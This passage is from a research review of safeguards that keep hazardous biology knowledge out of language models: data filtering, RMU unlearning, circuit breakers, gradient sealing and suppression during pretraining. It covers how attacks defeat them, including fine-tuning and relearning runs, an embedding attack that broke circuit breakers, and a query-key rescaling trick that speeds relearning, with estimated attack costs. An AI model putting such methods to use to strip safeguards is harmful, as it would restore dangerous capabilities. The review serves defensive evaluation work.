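| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Broad filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models did better on general knowledge, shown as negative penalties, because they spent the freed training time on other articles. Selective Gradient Masking removed the most biology and kept far more of the neighbouring sciences than the broad filter did. A 95% penalty means the model matches one trained with 5% of the original compute, while a 99% penalty means it matches one trained with 1%, a fivefold difference.

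Choosing between Shilov and colleagues' method and the narrow filter is harder, because their method gives up a good deal of medicine and chemistry, and a little of everything else, for the last few points of forgetting. They favour it because it left the model with less biology knowledge at any fixed level of performance on other subjects. Their comparison includes checkpoints from throughout training, while the table shows only the end of each run. In the bilingual experiment, they also varied the number of labelling mistakes. Their method removed more Spanish than filtering did whenever the labels missed some of it, and the advantage was clearest when the labels caught between 40% and 80% of it. With perfect labels, filtering removed Spanish just as well and preserved more of the model's other knowledge.

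These results all come from very small models, and the team presents them as a proof of concept. Biology made up almost 4% of the Wikipedia text, probably a larger share than weapons-related material makes up in a real corpus. The models were too small for a benchmark such as WMDP-Bio to give a meaningful score, so the evidence comes from how well they predicted text.

### What the filters miss

O'Brien and colleagues found that their blocklist caught about 98% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test set. They did not measure the rate in the training corpus, where labelling enough documents would have been a large job. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 1% of their 410 million web documents were hazardous. A filter that caught 98% of those would still let about 80,000 through. Their corpus was in English and their classifier had trained only on English, so the experiment did not measure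 the errors a developer would face with a multilingual corpus.

Rathi and Radford studied the effect of labeling mistakes by randomly flipping some of their classifier's labels. The classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens. Raising that rate slightly made filtering much less effective, and further increases did progressively less additional damage. Random mistakes are probably less harmful than real ones, because a real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of text every time.

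A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold, so that it removes nearly all the hazardous text along with a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that this works if the model is large enough, because a larger model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains, though it still performs somewhat worse in every subject. The labels can also be fairly rough. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents filtered only slightly worse than those trained on labels for single tokens.

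It is unsettled whether the hazardous text that filters miss matters more or less in larger models. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew. Shilov and colleagues expect larger models to need more accurate filters. They cite research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants malicious documents in the training data. It found that the number of planted documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. A filter with a given error rate misses more documents in a larger corpus, so by this reasoning the risk rises.

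Both findings may be right within the range each covers. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the trend could reverse if a sufficiently capable model learned a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses. Their labels also came from models far more capable than the ones they were training, an advantage frontier developers don't have. The largest model in any of these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, so the question remains open for the models that developers worry about most.

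Even if a classifier labelled every document correctly, a model may still assemble a hazardous ability from text that looks harmless, as Bogen and colleagues described. Rathi and Radford suggest instead filtering passages by their measured influence on the ability, but they did not try it.

### What developers have disclosed

O'Brien and colleagues list Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the frontier developers that have mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but found that none had given precise details of what it filtered, how, how much, or how it checked the result. Rathi and Radford describe the filtering at most leading laboratories as basic. Both are outside summaries of company documents and may be out of date.

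Anthropic has supported more of the published research than this suggests. Rathi is affiliated with the company, several of its staff worked on Selective Gradient Masking, and in 2025 it published its own experiments on filtering out text about CBRN weapons. Those projects tested methods on experimental models, so they don't show how the company filters the data for Claude. By contrast, Anthropic has published attack counts and the number of red-teaming hours for its classifiers.

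Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of what a filter removes could lead an attacker to the most useful documents. O'Brien's group withheld its collection of filtered text for a similar reason, but released its code, models and error rates. A developer could likewise report how often its filter fails without publishing the removed text.

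## Do unlearning and circuit breakers remove knowledge or suppress it?

Filtering the training data only helps if the developer does it before training the model. If tests of a finished model show that it can help with hazardous virology, the developer has to retrain it from scratch or change the existing weights. Unlearning and circuit breakers change the weights with a short round of extra training, which may remove the knowledge or only hide it.

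### Representation misdirection

Li and colleagues published an unlearning method along with the WMDP benchmark, and other researchers call it representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). One version of their paper takes its training target from prompts that describe a novice, but the version in general use has a random target. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) gives its form. The developer chooses a layer of the model, a random direction u (a list of numbers with a total length of 1) and a scale c. The model then trains on a "forget" set of hazardous text and a "retain" set of ordinary text:

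forget loss = average over hazardous tokens t of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over ordinary tokens t of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

total loss = forget loss + α · retain loss

The model's activations at token t in the chosen layer are h(t), and those of a frozen copy of the original model are h₀(t). The double bars with the small 2 denote squared distance, and α sets how strongly training protects ordinary abilities. The forget loss pulls the activations on hazardous text towards c·u, while the retain loss keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

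The forget loss reaches zero only when every hazardous token produces the same activations, which *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes as a collapse to a single point. Later layers then receive the same input whatever the hazardous text was about, so they have no basis for a useful prediction.

Li and colleagues computed the loss at one layer and updated only that layer and the two before it, which saved enough memory to apply the method to a model with 34 billion parameters. Their forget set for biology consisted of papers used to write the benchmark questions, but not the questions themselves. They collected general biology papers for the retain set, but the method worked better with Wikipedia text, because training on related subjects risked teaching the model the hazardous material again.

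| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | General academic test (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, unlearned | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B, unlearned | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

Guessing scores 25% on all three tests. These figures come from the version with the novice target. *RA²* (2026) reports similar scores for RMU on Zephyr, 27.3% for biology and 26.7% for cybersecurity.

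Unlearning damaged more of the model's other knowledge than is visible in the general scores. After unlearning, Zephyr did much worse on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, which cover introductory material that a student or network administrator would need. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

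Two results suggested that the knowledge was gone rather than hidden. Linear probes trained to read the correct answers from the unlearned models' activations did only slightly better than guessing. An automated jailbreak, tried on one biology question and one cybersecurity question, got the answers from the original Yi model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing.

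### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, kept RMU's two-part design and changed the target. RMU's scale c takes a lot of tuning, and a random direction isn't necessarily the least useful one for producing a harmful answer. They instead trained the model until its activations on harmful text were at right angles to those of the original model:

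rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h₀, h))

The cosine is 1 when the new activations h point the same way as the original activations h₀, and 0 when the two are at right angles. Taking the maximum with zero stops training from pushing the activations past a right angle. A retain loss like RMU's protects ordinary text. Its weight rises from zero during training while the weight on the rerouting loss falls by half, until the two are equal. Training therefore focuses on disrupting the harmful processing at first, then gradually gives more weight to preserving everything else.

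The developer freezes the original weights and trains low-rank adapters, which are pairs of thin matrices whose product is added to an original matrix as a correction. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has about 131,000. In a 2026 replication, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* attached rank-16 adapters to every linear layer in roughly the first twenty layers and trained them for 500 steps.

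A model trained to refuse declines harmful requests, so it never produces the activations that circuit breakers need to reroute. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the requests from their training data and kept the harmful answers. They also added examples of proper refusals to the retain set so that the model would keep refusing.

They then tested the models on harmful requests, both plain and under nine kinds of attack that had not appeared in training. The average success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B, while scores for conversation and general knowledge barely changed. These tests measured whether the models gave harmful answers, so they show little about what the models still knew.

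Zou and colleagues presented circuit breakers as removing a model's ability to produce harmful outputs. Schwinn (2024) challenged their evidence in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reaching a 100% success rate with a few changes to one of their attacks. The attack manipulates the numbers a model receives in place of words and requires access to the model's weights. Schwinn acknowledges that the result might not carry over to more ordinary attackers.

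Latent adversarial training builds a similar attack into training. A simulated attacker disturbs the model's hidden activations to bring out the unwanted behaviour, and the model learns to behave properly anyway. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes adding it to existing methods for resisting jailbreaks and for unlearning. In *RA²*, adding it to RMU did not lower Zephyr's WMDP-Bio score under ordinary questioning, which was 31.7% with the addition and 27.3% without it. Any advantage would have to appear when someone attacks the model.

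### Telling removal from suppression

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. A method has removed that fact if the weights afterwards would look no different, apart from random variation in training, had the true answer been 1949. In the notation of information theory, the condition is

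I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the model's original weights and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. The mutual information I measures how much the weights reveal about the answer. If it is above zero, the fact is still there in some form, and the method has at least partly suppressed it.

Li and colleagues' checks can't establish whether unlearning removed the knowledge. A probe reads activations, and Deeb and Roger point out that a fact can remain in the weights without showing up in the activations. Resisting one jailbreak is also weak evidence that a model will resist the next. Deeb and Roger cite work in which people broke RMU with hand-written jailbreaks although it had resisted many automated ones.

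Relearning is a more direct check, in which a researcher trains the unlearned model a little further to see whether the knowledge returns. But if the training text contains the hazardous knowledge, a high score afterwards may only show that the model learned it again. Counting the training steps doesn't rule this out, because nobody knows how many steps a model without the knowledge would have needed.

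In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on 5 to 1,000 examples from the hazardous forget set, the harmless retain set or Wikipedia articles with almost no hazardous content. An encyclopedia article on an unrelated subject can't teach virology, so any virology knowledge that returns after training on such articles must have been in the weights already. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) summarises the finding that even a small amount of benign, unrelated text can bring hazardous knowledge back.

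Deeb and Roger used related facts but kept the ones they trained on separate from the ones they tested. They chose facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unconnected historical events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. For comparison, they gave the original model the same retraining:

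recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after retraining

They tested RMU on Llama 3 8B along with two other methods, one that trains the model to predict the forget set badly and one that trains it on wrong answers. When unlearning left performance on other subjects nearly intact, the recovery rate for facts from pretraining was at least 88% for all three. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. In one series of RMU tests, they increased the strength until accuracy on the retained subjects fell to 25%, and retraining still restored most of the forgotten facts.

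Guessing gets about 25% of these questions right, so a recovery rate would be well above zero even if a method had removed everything, but 88% is too high for guessing to explain. Deeb and Roger also checked that the retraining wasn't teaching the answers. They invented names with random birth years and trained a model that had never seen them on some of these people. It got at most 31.2% on the rest.

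The invented birthdays also produced the one favourable result for unlearning. When the researchers taught the model these facts by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, though it remained high for RMU. Recently learned facts may be easier to erase than facts from pretraining. Hazardous knowledge mostly comes from pretraining, so experiments on newly taught facts can overstate how well a method works.

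Recovering a fact is strong evidence that it was suppressed, but a fact that isn't recovered might still be present. For example, a method could hide each fact in a separate part of the model, so that recovering some of them wouldn't help recover the rest. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

### What the 2026 studies found

A safeguard can seem robust if researchers test it only at a low learning rate, meaning that each training step changes the model only slightly. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, retrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B protected by earlier methods, including RMU and circuit breakers, at a range of learning rates. Several safeguards lasted the whole run of about 500 steps at the lowest rate, but every post-training method failed at higher rates,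 usually in fewer than a hundred steps.

Unmodified Llama scored 48% on WMDP-Bio before this retraining and over 60% after it, so the retraining taught the model new facts or gave it practice with the test. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how little the safeguards delay an attacker than of how much old knowledge survived in the weights.

Rosati and colleagues then built their own safeguard, which rewrites the weights so that the model's answers stay practically the same but further training becomes unstable. At high enough strength, it withstood every learning rate they tried. It removes no knowledge, so a model can resist relearning without having forgotten anything. They also proved that an attacker with enough expertise can undo the safeguard, though doing so makes the model larger.

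Methods tend to do better in their developers' tests than in tests by others. Casper and colleagues report that developers of such defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while the best outside test known to Casper's team found resistance to several hundred training steps. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a promising result on Zephyr, but there is reason for caution because the method's own developers ran the test and the attack was mild. After relearning from 60 hazardous samples, accuracy on WMDP-Bio returned to 63% with a standard unlearning method, but reached only 36% when the new protection was added.

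One explanation for RMU's fragility, from *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), is that RMU mostly changes activations along the few directions in which they already vary most, where later training easily reverses the changes. The paper proposes changing activations only along directions in which they vary little.

Recovered accuracy does not always show that a method had hidden the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that relearning raised the accuracy of an RMU-treated Zephyr on the forgotten material by about 28 percentage points, from near chance. Relearning raised accuracy by about 17 points after a cruder method, which trains the model to do badly on hazardous text. But that method had badly damaged the whole model, and the same relearning also raised its score on general questions from 26% to 55%. Some of the apparent recovery was therefore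 repair of the model's general ability, so a careful test has to track that as well.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two safeguards designed to make refusals survive fine-tuning. They used two well-known attacks that target the weights or the start of the answer and need no fine-tuning. Success rates rose from below 10% in most tests to between 16% and 96%, depending on the safeguard, the model and the set of harmful requests. Both safeguards were meant to stop an attacker from teaching the model something harmful, but the model already had much of the knowledge from pretraining. The requests covered harm in general, so the figures don't show how much specialised weapons knowledge the attacks would release.

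### A gate inside the weights

RMU and circuit breakers work much like a classifier gate. The model must still distinguish hazardous text from other text in some way, because it scrambles its activations only on hazardous text. The scrambling spoils the answer, much as a classifier would block it. If later training undoes the scrambling, the answer comes back, because the knowledge was still in the model.

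An attacker who has the weights can run the model without a classifier, but the effects of unlearning are in every copy of the weights and take some work to remove. The section on open weights covers how much more work an attacker faces with a model pretrained on filtered data.

A classifier on a hosted model is also a separate check, so it can catch a harmful answer after the main model's own training has failed, and it can alert the developer, who may close the account. If RMU or a circuit breaker fails, nothing else in the model will catch the harmful answer. When either method works, the model may produce gibberish, which gives the developer no record of an attack and a legitimate virologist no explanation.

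These methods still have advantages. They work on a finished model, so a developer who discovers a hazard late doesn't have to repeat pretraining. They can also need little computation. The unlearning method in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) can run much faster than retraining, and a developer can reapply its update after a customer's fine-tuning has weakened it. Circuit breakers add no computation to each answer, while a separate classifier does.

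Both methods give substantial protection against people who can only send prompts. Several of the attacks that rarely succeeded against circuit breakers need only a prompt. In *RA²*, RMU also kept Zephyr's score on hazardous biology at 27.7% when a harmless question came first. Circuit breakers can also stop a model from using hazardous information that a user supplies in the prompt, which filtered models cannot do.

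Hand-written jailbreaks of RMU showed that prompts can still get some of the knowledge out. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that supposedly forgotten facts were often easier to recover through questions that require several steps of reasoning than through direct questions. The methods it tested seem to have blocked direct recall of a fact but left related knowledge in place.

McKinney and colleagues say their method aims for "output suppression", and they offer no formal guarantee that it removes any knowledge. Suppression may be enough for a hosted model. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach, but they prefer to aim for removal because researchers can't try every jailbreak and so tend to overestimate how well a model resists them.

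## Which safeguards survive when an attacker has the weights?

A classifier offers no protection against someone who has the weights. Refusal training does little better, and Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A few hundred steps of further training usually undid RMU and circuit breakers too, but filtering the pretraining data has held up longer. The main evidence for filtering comes from attacks that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their own models.

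### Fine-tuning the filtered models

An attacker who has a filtered model must teach it what the filter kept out. O'Brien's group simulated this attack with very good material, the same hazardous-biology papers that had supplied the blocklist's terms. They trained each model on the papers twice, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two runs changed all the weights, and two trained only low-rank adapters. The attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors.

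The team reports that the filtered models resisted the entire attack, which involved more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing post-training safeguards had withstood. The attack also used more steps and more different training examples than any of those in the ten earlier studies the team compared it with, all of which tested open-weight language models with at least a billion parameters.

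The team then repeated the procedure with ordinary Wikipedia text instead of the biology papers. Circuit breakers quickly stopped working, with or without latent adversarial training, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. As in Łucki and colleagues' tests of unlearning, the knowledge that returned must already have been in the weights, and the filtered models had little to regain. A company could also disable circuit breakers by accident when adapting a model to its own documents.

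A third attack disturbed the model's activations at five layers without changing the weights. The team tuned the disturbance on 32 questions to bring out correct answers. It worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions but not on cloze questions, and the team suspects that it brought out general test-taking tricks for multiple choice. Circuit breakers combined with latent adversarial training resisted the attack better than filtering did on multiple choice, but filtering resisted it better on cloze.

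The protection seems to depend on what the developer filters out. O'Brien's group also attacked another team's models, whose training data had excluded toxic text, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune than unfiltered ones. Casper and colleagues report that, in the research they reviewed, filtering out a whole field of science or engineering built durable safeguards, but filtering out a narrow scientific topic did not. They also cite a study that found one implementation of filtering ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss.

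### Identical outputs, different learning speeds

These tests measure how long a model takes to relearn. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can mislead, because two versions of a model can give identical answers and still learn at very different speeds.

Their example comes from attention heads. Each head computes a list of numbers called a query for one token and a key for another, then multiplies the two to get a score. If someone multiplies all the query weights by a number α and divides all the key weights by α, the changes cancel:

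(αq) · (k/α) = q · k

The model's outputs stay the same, but further training has a different effect. Plain gradient descent changes each weight by −ηg, where g is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight and η is the learning rate. After the rescaling, one step has the following effect, measured in the original units:

change in a query weight = −ηg/α²

change in a key weight = −ηg·α²

With α = 8, the first step moves the key weights 64 times as far as it otherwise would, and the query weights one sixty-fourth as far. The attacker needs no data to make this change, just a single pass through the query and key weights. Only an experiment can show whether the whole model learns faster or slower as a result. The formulas hold exactly for plain gradient descent, and other training procedures need their own analysis.

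The team tested this on two of the models O'Brien's group had published, the unfiltered one and the one with the strong filter. They fine-tuned both on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions with their answers and held back another 100 for testing. Each run lasted 293 updates, and they ran each version three times, with the questions in a different order each time.

| Model | α | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Median updates to reach 60% in training |
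|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Rescaling the filtered model made its training accuracy match the unfiltered model's. The unfiltered model had trained on all the hazardous text, but rescaling it made it learn more slowly than the filtered one. In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues conclude that O'Brien's results "are simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning the numbers used to represent the model.

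Their experiment is too limited to support that conclusion. It ran for about a thirtieth as many steps as O'Brien's attack and trained on quiz questions rather than scientific papers, so it can't show whether a rescaled filtered model would catch up during the long attack. Training accuracy also includes questions the model has just practised. On the held-out questions, rescaling reduced the filtered model's deficit from 14.7 points to six. With 100 questions and three runs, the remaining deficit and part of the improvement could both be due to chance.

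The speed comparison is coarse too. The team checked accuracy every 25 updates, so 125 and 150 updates are only one check apart. Without rescaling, the filtered model's held-out score was about the same as the score from always choosing the longest answer on the full WMDP-Bio benchmark, so some of what each model learned in this attack may have been how to take the test.

The team sped up the filtered model but never tried to speed up the unfiltered one, which is the biggest gap in the design. An attacker could rescale either model, so the relevant comparison is between the two at their fastest. A developer who slowed an unfiltered model by rescaling it would gain almost nothing, because an attacker could rescale it back just as easily.

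The objection is weaker against the Wikipedia result, because rescaling changes how fast a model learns from its training text but can't add facts about viruses that the text lacks.

### Why missing information doesn't guarantee slow relearning

In their discussion section, Rosati and colleagues describe their result as a limit on certification, not on the usefulness of filtering or unlearning. They argue that a developer can't prove a model will be slow to relearn just by showing how little hazardous information its weights contain. By this argument, even meeting Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, under which the weights reveal nothing about the correct answer, would not prove that relearning will be slow.

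Let τ be the recovery time, the smallest number of updates after which an attacker's loss on the hazardous task falls to a chosen threshold. A certificate is a lower bound B on τ that depends only on the amount of hazardous information and holds for every model with that amount. Rescaling changes τ but leaves the information the same. The certificate therefore has to hold for the fastest version as well:

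B ≤ the smallest τ among all rescaled versions of the model

A small example shows how low this can be. Suppose an input X is either −1 or +1 and the right answer is X itself. The model outputs a·X, where a is its only weight, and the developer releases it with a = 0. Its output is always zero, so it reveals nothing about the answer. The attacker trains it with the loss

loss = ½(a − 1)²

The slope at a = 0 is −1, so one step with a learning rate of 1 sets a to 1, after which the model gets every answer right. No certificate based on information alone can guarantee that an attacker will need more than one update to restore the knowledge in a class of models that includes this one.

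The model learned at once because its input already contained the useful feature and only the connection to the output was missing. A language model trained on filtered data may be in a similar position with hazardous virology, since it still has much of the general biology and language that the subject builds on. The proof doesn't establish how close the analogy is for a real model, so that has to be tested experimentally.

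Conversely, a model can retain all the information and still relearn slowly. Rosati and colleagues describe a one-weight model that learns a harmful fact and then trains on harmless examples, each of which shrinks the weight towards zero. The weight's sign still encodes the fact exactly, but the fact barely affects the model's output, and an attacker needs more training steps to recover the fact than if the model had learned it last. In a related experiment on language models with 160 million parameters, recovery tended to be faster when the target material came later in training.

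These examples are also relevant to unlearning. The team trained a tiny language model to lose its ability to tell two kinds of news story apart, and the model took 280 updates to recover it. A rescaled copy with identical outputs recovered it in 25. The comparison comes from a single run, but it shows why a developer who reports a recovery time should also say which weights, training procedures and rescalings the attacker could try.

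### Suppressing the subject during pretraining

A developer can train on the removed documents instead of just discarding them. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models to predict those documents badly while ordinary pretraining continued on the rest. The subject to suppress was medicine, and the models had 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters.

They first removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of the tokens in the corpus. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed text. Leaving out the details of the optimiser, the two steps are:

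ordinary step: θ ← θ − η · (gradient of the loss on kept text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + c·η · (gradient of the loss on removed medical text)

Here θ is the model's weights, and c sets the strength of the suppression. The value of c was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. The added term raises the model's error on medical text, and the next ordinary steps repair some of the damage to other subjects.

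To measure resistance, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on articles from the medical database PubMed until it predicted unseen PubMed text as well as a model trained on the full corpus. The table shows how many million tokens this took. For the fourth column, they applied RMU to the filtered model after pretraining.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
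|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, suppression multiplied the fine-tuning required by about 20. This advantage grew with model size, while RMU added little at any size. Suppression raised the largest model's error on biology questions slightly more than filtering alone did, and its error on general academic questions rose modestly.

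The absolute amounts are small, however. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of what the largest model was pretrained on, or the length of a few hundred scientific papers. Every method in the table failed before the attack ended. The model with only document filtering failed after about 100,000 tokens, far fewer than the 305 million that O'Brien's models resisted. Part of the explanation may be the measure, because predicting PubMed text requires the style and vocabulary of medical papers as well as facts, and a model may learn the style and vocabulary quickly. The results on medical questions support this caution. The suppressed model was still worse than the filtered one at the end of a longer attack, although by then it was no worse than the token-filtered model.

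Judging by the token-filtering column, how little a model knows at release is also a poor guide to how much fine-tuning an attacker must do. Rathi and Radford's largest token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with 7,000 times less compute. But in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, which differed in many ways, token filtering only roughly doubled the fine-tuning needed compared with document filtering.

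Glarou and Jaggi saw this when they varied their method. Pretraining uses an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients. When the ordinary and suppression steps shared those averages, the finished model was far worse at medicine, but nearly all of the extra damage disappeared in the first few fine-tuning steps. Keeping the averages separate gave similar or greater resistance and did much less harm to the model's performance in biology.

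Suppression was harder to undo when it started later in pretraining, but starting at the beginning did less damage to the model's other knowledge. In a 521-million-parameter model, undoing suppression that started 60% of the way through took 16 times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times for suppression that started at the beginning.

Rosati and colleagues' objection may apply more strongly to this method than to filtering. Suppression deliberately moves the weights to values that make medicine hard to learn, and an attacker might find a way to undo that with little compute. Glarou and Jaggi let their attacker choose the best learning rate and schedule, but didn't test rescaling. They also pretrained each model only once.

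### Making a finished model harder to teach

Developers who already have a trained model could try to block the learning itself. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, do this by acting on gates, components in each layer that let signals through or hold them back. When an attacker fine-tunes the model, the gradient for a gate's weights is

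gradient = c · φ′(u) · h

Here u is the number entering the gate, h is the layer's input, and c collects the effects of the rest of the model. When u is strongly negative, φ is almost flat, so its slope φ′(u) is close to zero and the gate's weights receive almost no learning signal.

The method has three steps. The team briefly trains a disposable copy of the model on a sample of forbidden material and notes which gates receive larger inputs afterwards. It discards the copy and returns to the original. It then trains the original to answer forbidden questions badly and ordinary questions normally, with an extra penalty on the chosen gates:

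seal loss = average of max(0, u − τ)²

Here τ is a negative threshold, unrelated to the recovery time above. The penalty pushes each gate's input down to this threshold and no further.

On Zephyr-7B, the team attacked with 150 training updates on hazardous documents that the defender had not used. After 125 updates, the defended model's WMDP-Bio accuracy was 34.1%, compared with 65.4% for the undefended model. But a model treated with RMU scored 34.8%. Since other researchers have repeatedly broken RMU, its success here suggests that the attack was mild. The learning rate was also low, and earlier work by Rosati's group found that several safeguards hold at low rates and fail at higher ones.

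In a second test, the attacker fine-tuned models on facts about invented authors, whom the models initially knew nothing about. Gradient sealing clearly helped with some smaller models, but on Qwen3.5-9B it failed when the attacker and the defender used different facts about the same authors. The sealed model scored 92.9 on a measure of how readily it reproduced the facts, compared with 90.9 for the undefended model. When both sides used the same facts, sealing reduced the score to 45.1. The failure is more relevant because a real defender wouldn't know which hazardous documents an attacker will choose.

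The seal is also partial. In a smaller Qwen model, the average slope at the chosen gates fell by about 24% on forbidden text and 11% on ordinary text. The team did not compare the method with pretraining data filtering, so the results can't show whether a developer could use it instead.

### Compute or data

Developers already rely on data filtering for specialised biology models. Protein language models learn to predict missing amino acids in protein sequences, and researchers use them to study and design proteins. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained these models on data with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins, especially at larger sizes, and mostly preserved their performance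 on other proteins.

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the withheld sequences and measured how many exaFLOPs (units of 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) it took to match an unfiltered model at predicting viral proteins.

| Parameters | Computation to recover |
|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | under 0.04 exaFLOPs |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs |

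The figures are ranges because the team tested the models only at intervals. For the largest model, the computation would cost between $47 and $79 on rented Nvidia H100 processors. The team had expected larger models to need less data, since they learn more from each step, but filtering also leaves them further behind. Still, model size alone could explain most or all of the difference in cost between the 650-million-parameter and 3-billion-parameter models, because the larger one uses 4.1 times as much computation per token.

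The filter had allowed data on non-viral proteins. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of how mutations affect these proteins improved its predictions for viral proteins enough to close 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so a substantial gap remained.

These costs exclude finding the data, which is reasonable for protein models because most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues see some encouragement for controls on data access, because their models predicted a viral family well only after training on sequences from that family and learned little about it from other families. However, they trained each model only once, and their benchmarks measure prediction rather than the ability to design a dangerous virus.

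Computation is cheap for language models as well. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of O'Brien's attack would cost about $50, assuming the reported 17 hours covered all four runs. If each run took 17 hours, the cost would still be only about $170. But Maiwald and colleagues describe the 305 million tokens as the amount needed to recover the lost knowledge, whereas O'Brien's group reports that its models still resisted at that point. The $50 would therefore pay for an attack of that length, which might not succeed.

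O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not much in absolute terms. Someone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to get. The WMDP paper reports that its datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, from which the group infers that collecting good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help. Truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble than the WMDP datasets, which are deliberately milder.

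The size of this barrier is uncertain. A web filter removes text that was on the web, so an attacker can look for the same documents, and the WMDP papers are available to researchers who apply for them. Part of the $200,000 went to benchmark questions, which an attacker doesn't need. Nobody knows how much poorly chosen data would weaken an attack. O'Brien's group used a collection assembled by experts and left that question to future work.

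Filtering means attackers need data to restore the missing knowledge, which probably delays novices most. A novice may not know which papers matter or notice when the model has learned something wrong. A group with trained biologists could choose the papers well, but could also learn from them directly. Novices would be delayed less if someone with more expertise fine-tuned the model first and published the result, because they could use that copy without needing the data or computation.

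## Which safeguards survive fine-tuning through a hosted service?

Fine-tuning through a hosted service gives a customer more control over a model than prompting does, but less than holding the weights. The customer can change the model, while the developer can read the data before training, monitor every exchange afterwards, put classifiers around the customer's version and withdraw it. The customer also has little say over the training. In *Trojan-Speak*, Sel, He and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who can supply examples, or rewards that score the model's answers, but can't adjust the technical settings.

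An attacker could avoid a hosted service's safeguards by fine-tuning an open-weight model. Sel and colleagues argue that an attacker might still use a hosted service because hosted models reach dangerous levels of capability months or more than a year before open-weight ones, and because running an open-weight model of similar ability takes a lot of hardware.

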